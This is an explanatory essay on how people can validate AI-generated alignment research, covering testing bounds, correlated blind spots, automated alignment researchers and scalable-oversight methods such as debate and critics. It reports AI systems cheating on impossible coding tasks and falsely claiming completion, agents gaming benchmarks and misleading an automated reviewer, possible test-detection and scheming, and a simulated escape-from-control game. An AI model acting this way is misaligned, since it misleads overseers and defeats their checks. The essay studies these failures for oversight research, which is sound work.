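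The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

A run of 100 tests without a failure supports only the claim that the system fails less than about 3% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one of n tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the testers need about 4.7 million tests.

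Noticing failures may be harder than running the tests. Thirty thousand agents, roughly the number at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, could finish three million one-hour tasks in 100 hours. A person who spent one minute checking each result would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An automatic check is faster but can miss failures. If it notices only 40% of them, three million clean results support a failure rate below 2.5 in a million, compared with one in a million for a perfect check.

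The tests also have to be independent. If a system always behaves the same way in a given situation, three million runs covering only 100 situations amount to about 100 tests.

The bound also applies only to situations like the ones in the tests. If the tests leave out a share *q* of real use, the system could fail every time there, so the bound on its overall failure rate is roughly 3/n + *q*. If *q* is one in a thousand, three million perfect tests support a bound of only about one in a thousand, rather than one in a million. More tests of the same kind cannot bring the bound below *q*.

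It can be hard to tell in advance which situations are similar. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the proteins Claude designed to attach to 15 target molecules worked, but the rate ranged from 0% for some targets to 90% for the easiest. A validator who had tested only the easiest target would have expected a similar rate for the next one, where it might have been 0%.

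An AI system may also deliberately behave differently in tests than in real use. If it could recognise tests, and misbehaved only when it detected no sign of one, it would pass any number of them. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't easily confirm that the system failed to recognise them.

Developers can reduce *q* by first releasing a system to a small group of users and watching what happens, because real use covers more than any test they could design. This is probably the best evidence available when a failure is tolerable and someone would notice it. It does not help with failures too serious to risk even once, because the developers would learn of the problem only when it happened.

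## Judging research that can be neither proved nor quickly tested

Before an AI company releases a new system, somebody has to read the evidence and judge whether the system is safe enough. The company can run thousands of tests, but it can't write "this system will never turn on the people who use it" as a theorem for Lean to check, and the only complete test is to release the system and see what happens. People make similar judgements when they decide whether a research question is worth a year of work, or whether a dozen loosely related experiments support one conclusion.

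Mistaken judgements do more harm in alignment research than in most fields. If a referee approves a wrong paper in number theory, other mathematicians may find the error later, usually without much harm done. But developers' approval is the safeguard against releasing an unsafe system, so if they wrongly accept the evidence that a system is safe, they release it.

### Tasks with no answer key

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading plan for making very capable AI safe, in which AI agents do alignment research on their successor. Once people are satisfied, they release the successor, which works on the system after it, and people delegate a larger share of the research each time. Each round ends with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own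 goal. The estimate has to be calibrated. If developers put the risk of scheming at 1% for each of a hundred systems, about one of those systems should turn out to be scheming.

The four researchers, all at the UK's AI Security Institute, assume that the agents aren't scheming and argue that ordinary mistakes could still add up to a convincing but wrong assessment.

Their argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Experts can agree on whether someone has correctly done a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. A fuzzy task has no clear criterion for success, though it may still be easy to judge. For example, nobody can write exact rules for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but people can tell by looking. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because asking more people or asking them again doesn't correct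 the error.

Scientists have made such mistakes for decades at a time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory eventually led them to abandon the idea. They were able to correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea, and being wrong in the meantime was not disastrous. A company that releases a dangerous AI system because of a bad assessment may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

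Two of the fuzzy tasks matter most for a safety assessment. The first is judging how much a substitute for a dangerous test reveals about the real system. For example, researchers may test how honestly the AI answers questions, look for warning signs in its internal workings, or study a weaker model trained to misbehave. The second is combining many such results into a single estimate when they are not independent.

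### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers get these judgements wrong too. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons, apart from volume, why errors in AI-generated research could be harder to find.

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the errors that remain may be mostly ones reviewers miss. Suppose an AI's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training on their feedback removes 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The work now looks far better to the reviewers, who notice only 10 errors but still miss the other 20. Their catch rate has dropped from 80% to about 33%, although they are as careful as before.

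AI mistakes may also look unfamiliar. An agent that writes a test for scheming might save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing its purpose to the system being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so details that no reviewer would examine could reveal that the system is being tested.

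People may be unable to evaluate some arguments at all, because the arguments use concepts people don't have or rely on patterns an AI has picked up from enormous amounts of data. This is the most speculative of the four reasons. The closest existing case is the Riemann Hypothesis proof, which nobody could follow when Alpöge released it. Lean's kernel could check that proof, but no equivalent exists for an argument that an AI system is safe.

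The last reason is that AI errors are likely to be correlated. Copies of one model share training data and weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Agents trained with the same automatic scoring system will all have picked up its biases. Human reviewers also share biases with each other, and researchers in a field share assumptions.

There is some evidence that today's systems misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The developers could spot these false results because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the rates are weak evidence of how many would get past a careful reviewer who didn't know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors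 are fairly easy to catch, and their four reasons are a prediction about harder tasks. The prediction has a plausible mechanism but little direct measurement to support it so far.

### Ten checks and one blind spot

The effect of correlated errors is easy to underestimate. Suppose a system has a dangerous flaw and ten checks each miss it 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

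0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot that all ten checks share, and that otherwise they work as before. The chance that all ten miss it becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.100005

This is slightly more than 10%, roughly 17,000 times higher than the first figure.

If one system in five has the flaw and a safe system always passes, a validator who assumes independence will put the chance of a flaw at less than 2 in a million after ten clean results. With the shared blind spot, the true figure is about 2.4%, or one in 41. The ten results look the same in both cases, so the validator could not detect the mistake from them.

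More checks of the same kind hardly help. Four would leave a 10.7% chance of missing the flaw, and a thousand would leave 10%. One check of a different kind helps much more. Even if it misses half of all flaws, adding it to the ten lowers the chance to about 5%, as long as it doesn't share their blind spot. A validator should therefore care less about how many studies support a conclusion than about how much their methods differ.

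Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by AI agents that each offer evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers fail together, even though each is reasonable work.

Some shared assumptions are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are harder to spot. Three papers can depend on one another as a group even if no two of them are correlated. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which. Such a network could help, but only with dependencies somebody has thought of. A validator could also rely on a few key papers, which are easier to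 combine, but if an AI agent chooses the papers, the validator has to trust its choice.

One could try to measure the blind spot by planting known flaws and counting how many get past every check. By the 3/n rule, the checks would have to catch all of about 300 planted flaws to show that fewer than 1% get through. Even then, people can only plant flaws they can imagine, and those are probably the easiest for the checks to find.

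### Research that people can score

AI agents have done well at alignment research when people could define success as a number. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single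 chip, and shared the results.

The scoring worked as follows:

1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each, the team measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. If the untrained model scored 0.4 out of 1 and the trained one 0.7, the method closed half the gap.
2. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score 0, although the ordinary average is 60%.
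3. The team rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
4. It then tested the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and picked the best of them to try on larger models and in Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the untrained model in almost all Petri audits. "Mitigated" means the behaviour became less common but did not disappear.

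The team also paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to each spend up to eight hours on their own method. Their methods covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat them on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the top scorer of about 150. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would typically be about 5 points too high. Noise of that size can't explain a gap between 85% and 20%, but the chance to keep trying might explain much of it. In 30 further runs that started from a human researcher's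 idea, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs without one.

Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because of the argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. In the first version of their study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" instead. The new wording is more accurate because an AI model grades the answers on some benchmarks, and someone still had to judge that a given benchmark measures deception. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others, so choosing a good set matters.

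The agents also sometimes cheated. The team's monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10 it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a step that broke the rules. Some cases fell into more than one category. None of these became a reported result. However, Opus 4.8 powered the agents, reviewed their code before each run, and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating afterwards, so the checkers might share a blind spot. The 2.4% also excludes any cheating that the monitoring missed.

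In a last experiment, the team asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the improved model scored 65% on a Petri audit, against 72% for the released version. That is impressive for so little work, but the agent had been optimising for the same audit. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to work towards until someone has noticed a failure and built a benchmark for it.

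### Research that only experts can grade

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that have no score to improve. The team didn't want to rely on ordinary peer review, because the NeurIPS experiment with two committees implied that a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Instead, they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's work. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

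The team did this with two papers written for NeurIPS 2026. One was about describing and controlling the "personas" that language models take on. The other was about detecting when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was designed for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, including a one-day extension, plus $3,000 of model usage and time on specialised chips.

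The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own, but they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments, and spent much of the remaining time writing a paper to argue that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

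The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One agent's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but it usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts thought was clearly bad, and it mixed fatal problems with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both papers were poor, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one or rejected it too.

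Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They made the reviews and much of the agents' work public so that others could judge, and repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. They plan to test newer models. The result applies to mid-2026 systems on two questions and could soon be out of date.

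The study still offers a lesson about validators that newer models won't change. Nguyen and his fellow grader, David Africa, could judge the work with confidence because they had already done the research themselves. If the agents had been the first to answer the question, as they would be with a breakthrough, no such grader would exist. The team also found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results in the final papers, which were full of hedges. So the experts had to recognise weak research that looked weak, which is easier than noticing a subtle error in research that looks strong.

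At OpenAI, too, people stepped in on over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the company says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. Its figures leave out tasks whose success is hard to judge. People may step in more often on those tasks, or less often because they can't tell that anything is wrong.

### How much alignment research needs only a good test

Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people can check a large part of alignment work without relying so heavily on judgement. He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, such as the experiments on the ten failures, people check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts, or whether the mathematics is right. They can evaluate "conceptual research"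 only by thinking about it.

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, and that people have a good record of evaluating normal science, so they can hope to automate it first. They could then use this large supply of AI research to improve how they evaluate everything else. For example, they could test how well AI assistance helps people judge difficult work, or study how an AI's behaviour on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks that they can't. If they understood that well enough, they could trust some results because of what they knew about the system that produced them. They also wouldn't have to approve every step, but could review the work as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem.

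The conceptual part remains open. Carlsmith compares it to philosophy and predicting the future, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement or making clear progress. He also doubts that AI assistance could enable average crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory. All of this becomes harder if the AI systems are scheming, because they could withhold good ideas or distort the evidence about how they behave. Carlsmith is hopeful about eventually automating the conceptual part, but his plan depends on methods that don't exist yet.

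Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic about relying on tasks that people can check. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether an AI is honest. They can't score its designs directly, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict bad measurements. To find out whether its skill at prediction carries over to designing experiments, the developers would have to judge its designs, which they still can't do.

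Carlsmith's case is strong for individual experiments, but the two rejected papers suggest that normal science needs more judgement than his categories imply. Both papers were empirical and their experiments ran correctly, yet the experts objected to the choice of data and to what the agents concluded from it. Judgement matters even more in deciding whether to release a system. Validators could check every experiment in a safety assessment and still have to decide whether the experiments together rule out a dangerous system.

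It may be possible to measure how well people make such judgements. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts research that an expert can easily judge, or using finished projects that are too recent for the AI to have seen. Researchers could also hide errors in a set of papers and count how many the reviewers find, but this would only measure how well reviewers catch errors that somebody already understood.

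## Using AI to help the human check

For a breakthrough, no grader has already done the same research, so the validator needs other help, most obviously from another AI system. Scalable oversight covers the methods that use AI in this way. These methods try to help the validator catch more errors without becoming an expert, for example by pointing out a flaw or splitting a problem into pieces that a person can judge.

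### Testing a supervisor who knows less than the model

Researchers can tell whether such help works only if somebody knows the right answers, so they use questions that experts can answer but the people doing the checking can't. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues developed it the following year. It is called sandwiching because the model knows more than the people supervising it and less than the experts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a weaker group of people using a model to match the performance of a stronger group.

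A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Experts prepare questions and keep the answers to themselves.
2. Researchers measure how often non-experts are right without help, and how often the model is right by itself.
3. Non-experts answer with the method on trial.
4. Researchers mark their answers against the experts'.

People who answer questions with a model's help add something only if they score higher than the model does alone. If the model is right 75% of the time on questions with two options, people who accept all its answers will also score 75%. They would beat the 50% expected from guessing without having checked anything.

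Such a test uses only questions that some expert can already answer. Anyone who relies on the result when checking a breakthrough has to assume that the method works equally well on questions no expert can answer.

### Critics, smaller questions and debates

An AI critic takes a question and a proposed answer and lists possible flaws in the answer. The validator checks each one, then accepts or rejects the answer. This relies on Christiano's point about security flaws, that people can confirm a flaw much more easily than they can find it. It also relies on the critic finding the flaws that matter, because an empty list is only weak evidence that the answer is right if the critic would have missed them.

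Decomposition splits a question that is too big for anyone to judge into smaller ones, repeatedly if necessary, until a person can answer each one. Combining these answers gives an answer to the original question. To judge a drug trial, for example, one person might check how the doctors assigned patients to groups, another the arithmetic, and a third what happened to the patients who dropped out. In one version, iterated amplification, developers use the combined answers to train the AI, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains.

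The method assumes that answering the pieces answers the whole question and that small errors don't accumulate, as they can when research builds on a long series of accepted results. Some questions are also hard to split. For example, people who each read one of ten studies may never notice that all ten share a hidden assumption.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a person follows the argument and picks the winner. Developers can then use the verdict to train the debaters. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

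*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer defends the function by tracing what it does, step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying the library behaves differently. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses another version. The judge now only has to look up a version number, without reading the rest of the program.

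Debate is therefore a kind of decomposition in which the judge sees only the parts in dispute. If each round splits the disagreement into ten parts and the debaters pursue one of them, six rounds narrow it to one part in a million. That efficiency depends on a debater who knows which part to pursue.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Asking a chatbot a question and deciding whether to believe the reply is much the same. In many experiments, researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it is right only half the time. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. It is harder for debate to outperform open consultancy, because a good model usually chooses the right answer.

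### What the early experiments found

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and in 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues found the same for computer code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the critics in this work sometimes invented problems. Saunders's team also found that larger models were better critics, but their answers were harder to criticise.

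Two studies in 2022 found that short debates didn't help people answer difficult reading questions. Debate beat consultancy in 2023 and 2024, in experiments where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study with AI judges found much smaller benefits when the judges could see everything the debaters could. Some of the earlier gains probably came from debaters bringing evidence to the judge, not from better reasoning about it.

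### More research and no more accuracy

In the most encouraging early result, from Bowman's team in 2022, people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this result.

On one of the two question sets, which tested factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. The pattern isn't conclusive evidence of this, since harder questions probably lead to longer conversations anyway.

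This simple rule can produce a gain without any checking. Suppose each question has four options. A person knows the answer to 20% of the questions and guesses at the rest, which gives a score of 40%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. With the rule, they score

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76

or 76%, which beats both of them, although the person hasn't examined any of the model's reasoning. The person rejects a wrong answer only when they already know the right one, so the catch rate is 20%. For a breakthrough it would be zero.

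The explanation doesn't cover the other question set, which was about long stories. Participants had no time to read these in full, so they couldn't have known the answers. Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its success on those questions, so something else must have produced the gain.

They then ran their own experiments. In the main one, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, a participant first estimated how likely each option was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct. Half the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. Everyone did about 20 minutes of online research, without AI, and gave a final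 estimate.

Participants with the research list got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone got 75% right. Participants each did roughly 16 hours of research, but on average they scored no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer unread.

The research gave participants some information about whether GPT-4 was right, since they moved less towards its answer when it was wrong. But on average they still became more confident in the wrong answers after trying to verify them. One participant, who had found nothing to dispute GPT-4's answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." That conclusion follows only if the search would probably have found any mistake. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested points would lead a non-expert towards the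 right answer.

A smaller experiment with an older model went no better. The model scored 75% alone, people who talked to it scored 69%, and people who also read arguments for both answers scored 73%.

These experiments used models from 2023, simple kinds of help and mostly lay judges, and Recchia and colleagues say the results reveal little about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. The experiments still set a useful standard, because the team knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method had beaten open consultancy.

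### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Google DeepMind researchers warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Later that year, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested which kinds of help have this effect.

The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models was accurate. The team built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between verdicts as a measure of the checker's confidence. The checker was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people, not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

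Jain and colleagues then divided the work by giving people only the 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences and people were right on 71.3%, so the combined score rose to 89.3%. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people don't find the same sentences equally hard.

Next, the team tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Only one, showing people search results together with the quotations the checker had selected, raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It helped when the checker's verdict, which people didn't see, was right, and did no harm when it was wrong.

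When people saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence, they relied on the AI too much. The verdict and reasoning together helped them most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The verdict alone also seemed to lower their accuracy when it was wrong, but the effect was not statistically significant. Showing people two opposing sets of arguments, a simple form of debate, avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy. The arguments were twice as long as any other kind of help, and people may have ignored them.

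With a majority vote of people who saw the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%, better than the AI or the people alone. Practice may explain some of this, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unassisted people scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Seeing the evidence no longer made people more accurate, and seeing the full output, with the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help.

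The reported figures imply that the 91.3% system left about 167 errors, and that roughly 125 of them, about three-quarters, were in the 1,638 sentences the AI handled without human review. People check only the sentences the AI is unsure about, so they have no chance to catch an error it makes with confidence.

The team could measure any of this only because it had reliable labels from careful human raters. Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves.

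### Debates with newer models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported better results for debate with human judges. The 507 participants answered questions about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The team chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject.

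Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, to 57.6%, which still left them wrong more than four times in ten. Judges who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be chance. The consultant argued for the false statement as often as the true one, so the study doesn't show that debate beats open consultancy, a harder test in which the consultant chooses which side to argue.

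After a debate, 75% of human judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were correct, compared with 61% of all the judges in that analysis. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, gave 65.3% accuracy. Debates helped AI judges much less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read them, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may have been due to chance.

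Elasky and colleagues studied when AI judges benefit. In their version, one model writes a solution to a coding or logic problem and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points (raising *c* in the residual-error formula), while the share of correct solutions it rejected (*f*) changed little.

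In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failures, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the judges were not people, but a tired human validator might also repeat what the critic says.

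Debate may be more valuable during training. Wentworth worried that training an AI on a reviewer's approval also rewards answers that fool the reviewer. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, saw this happen when they trained a model on mathematics problems using the approval of a weaker AI judge. As training went on, the judge approved more answers, while fewer of them were right.

The team then had the same model also play a critic, which got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the answer. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at about 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the team trained it on the true answers. But in early trials the critic learned to fool the judge too. The judge favoured long text, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed the problem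 but prevented the critic from explaining anything complicated.

### As the gap grows

A method that works when the generator is slightly better than the validator may fail when it is far better. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly success declines as this gap grows in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent: a social game about finding a hidden culprit, a debate, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape control.

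The team rated the models in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. They took each model's general ability from a public website where people vote on which model answers better, and worked out how that ability translates into skill at each game.

Another approach is a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Oversight has to work at every step, so adding steps helps only if each one becomes much more reliable as the capability gap between the two models shrinks.

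Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of links and a total gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in the social game, 10.0% in the code game, 9.4% in the escape game and 51.7% in debate. The rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate has by far the highest rate, but it is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, by contrast, the models that hid flaws gained more from extra ability than the models that searched for them. All the overseers were AI models playing simplified games, and the models they oversaw misbehaved because the researchers had told them to, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a human validator would do. Still, anyone whose safety plan relies on oversight has to decide how large a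 capability gap it can tolerate, and this is one of the few attempts to estimate that.

### Flaws that no debater can find

Debate works in the software library example because the reviewer knows where the problem is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a case where the honest debater doesn't. A dishonest debater splits a question into many subclaims, each too hard to settle and at least one of them false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but can't find out which subclaim is false. If only one of 1,000 subclaims is false and the honest debater has to pick one at random, the judge will see the false one only one time in 1,000.

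The judge also cannot treat the opponent's failure to find a flaw as proof that the argument is sound, because a flawed argument with 1,000 hard steps looks the same to the judge as a sound one. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it had come up unplanned in experiments.

One reply is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. An honest opponent can then win with a reasonable amount of work, but the debater has to document every detail. For a large program, this means explaining how and why each part works, so debate loses the advantage of examining only the disputed piece.

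Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different reply, prover-estimator debate:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If the prover has hidden one so well that neither side can locate it, the estimator can give the subclaims low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that any particular probability is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation.

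However, some correct arguments also lose. Suppose a correct conclusion requires 100 independent subclaims to be true, and an estimator puts each at 99%. The conclusion then has a probability of about 37%, although each estimate is off by only one percentage point. The protocol guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the probability of the conclusion much. A programmer might achieve this by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the argument still holds even if the estimator doubts a few of them.

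A long mathematical proof is about as unstable as an argument can be, since one false step ruins it. When the claim is formal, a proof assistant can check each step. For other long arguments, a validator using this method will reject some true breakthroughs to avoid accepting false ones, which is probably the right choice where a mistake would be dangerous.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

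### Helpers with the same blind spots

A critic built from the same model as the generator may miss the same errors, and a shared blind spot can remove most of the benefit of extra checks, as with the ten tests that all missed the same flaw. This may have happened in Recchia's experiment, where GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the advice for checking them, and most of the advice was not useful when the answer was wrong.

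Carro and colleagues found a related effect in panels of AI judges that discussed a debate before voting. When all the judges were copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. In panels that mixed models, the reverse was true. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not improve the accuracy of seven copies of one model. Adding more judges of the same kind didn't help much.

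A partial reply is that a model can have different strengths in different roles. In Elasky's successful pairs, the same model wrote and criticised the solutions, and its criticism still exposed errors. Training can also set the roles against each other, as Kenton's did by rewarding the critic whenever the answer failed. But a reward can't teach a critic to notice something that neither it nor the judge has any way to recognise. Debaters who share a model might also cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues left out of their study.

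Using a different company's model would give more independence, though models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistakes. A critic also has to be better than the judge to be useful, and for the hardest results the only models good enough may be closely related to the generator, and so less independent. Jain's evidence-only help avoids part of this difficulty because a person can read the original source and reach a conclusion that the AI did not, although the AI still chose which sources to show.

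Outsiders can seldom tell how independent a check is. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, but only 4 clearly showed an independent validator. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they don't describe. Shi and DiFranzo also point out that the system that did the work may write the explanation, validation and statement of confidence used to justify it.

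### Training AI to be easier to check

Developers can also train the generator to produce reasoning that a weaker reader can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) describes one way to do this. A prover writes solutions to problems, and a verifier learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. The prover gets the highest reward for solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, provided they are actually correct when its role is "helpful" and wrong when its role is "sneaky".

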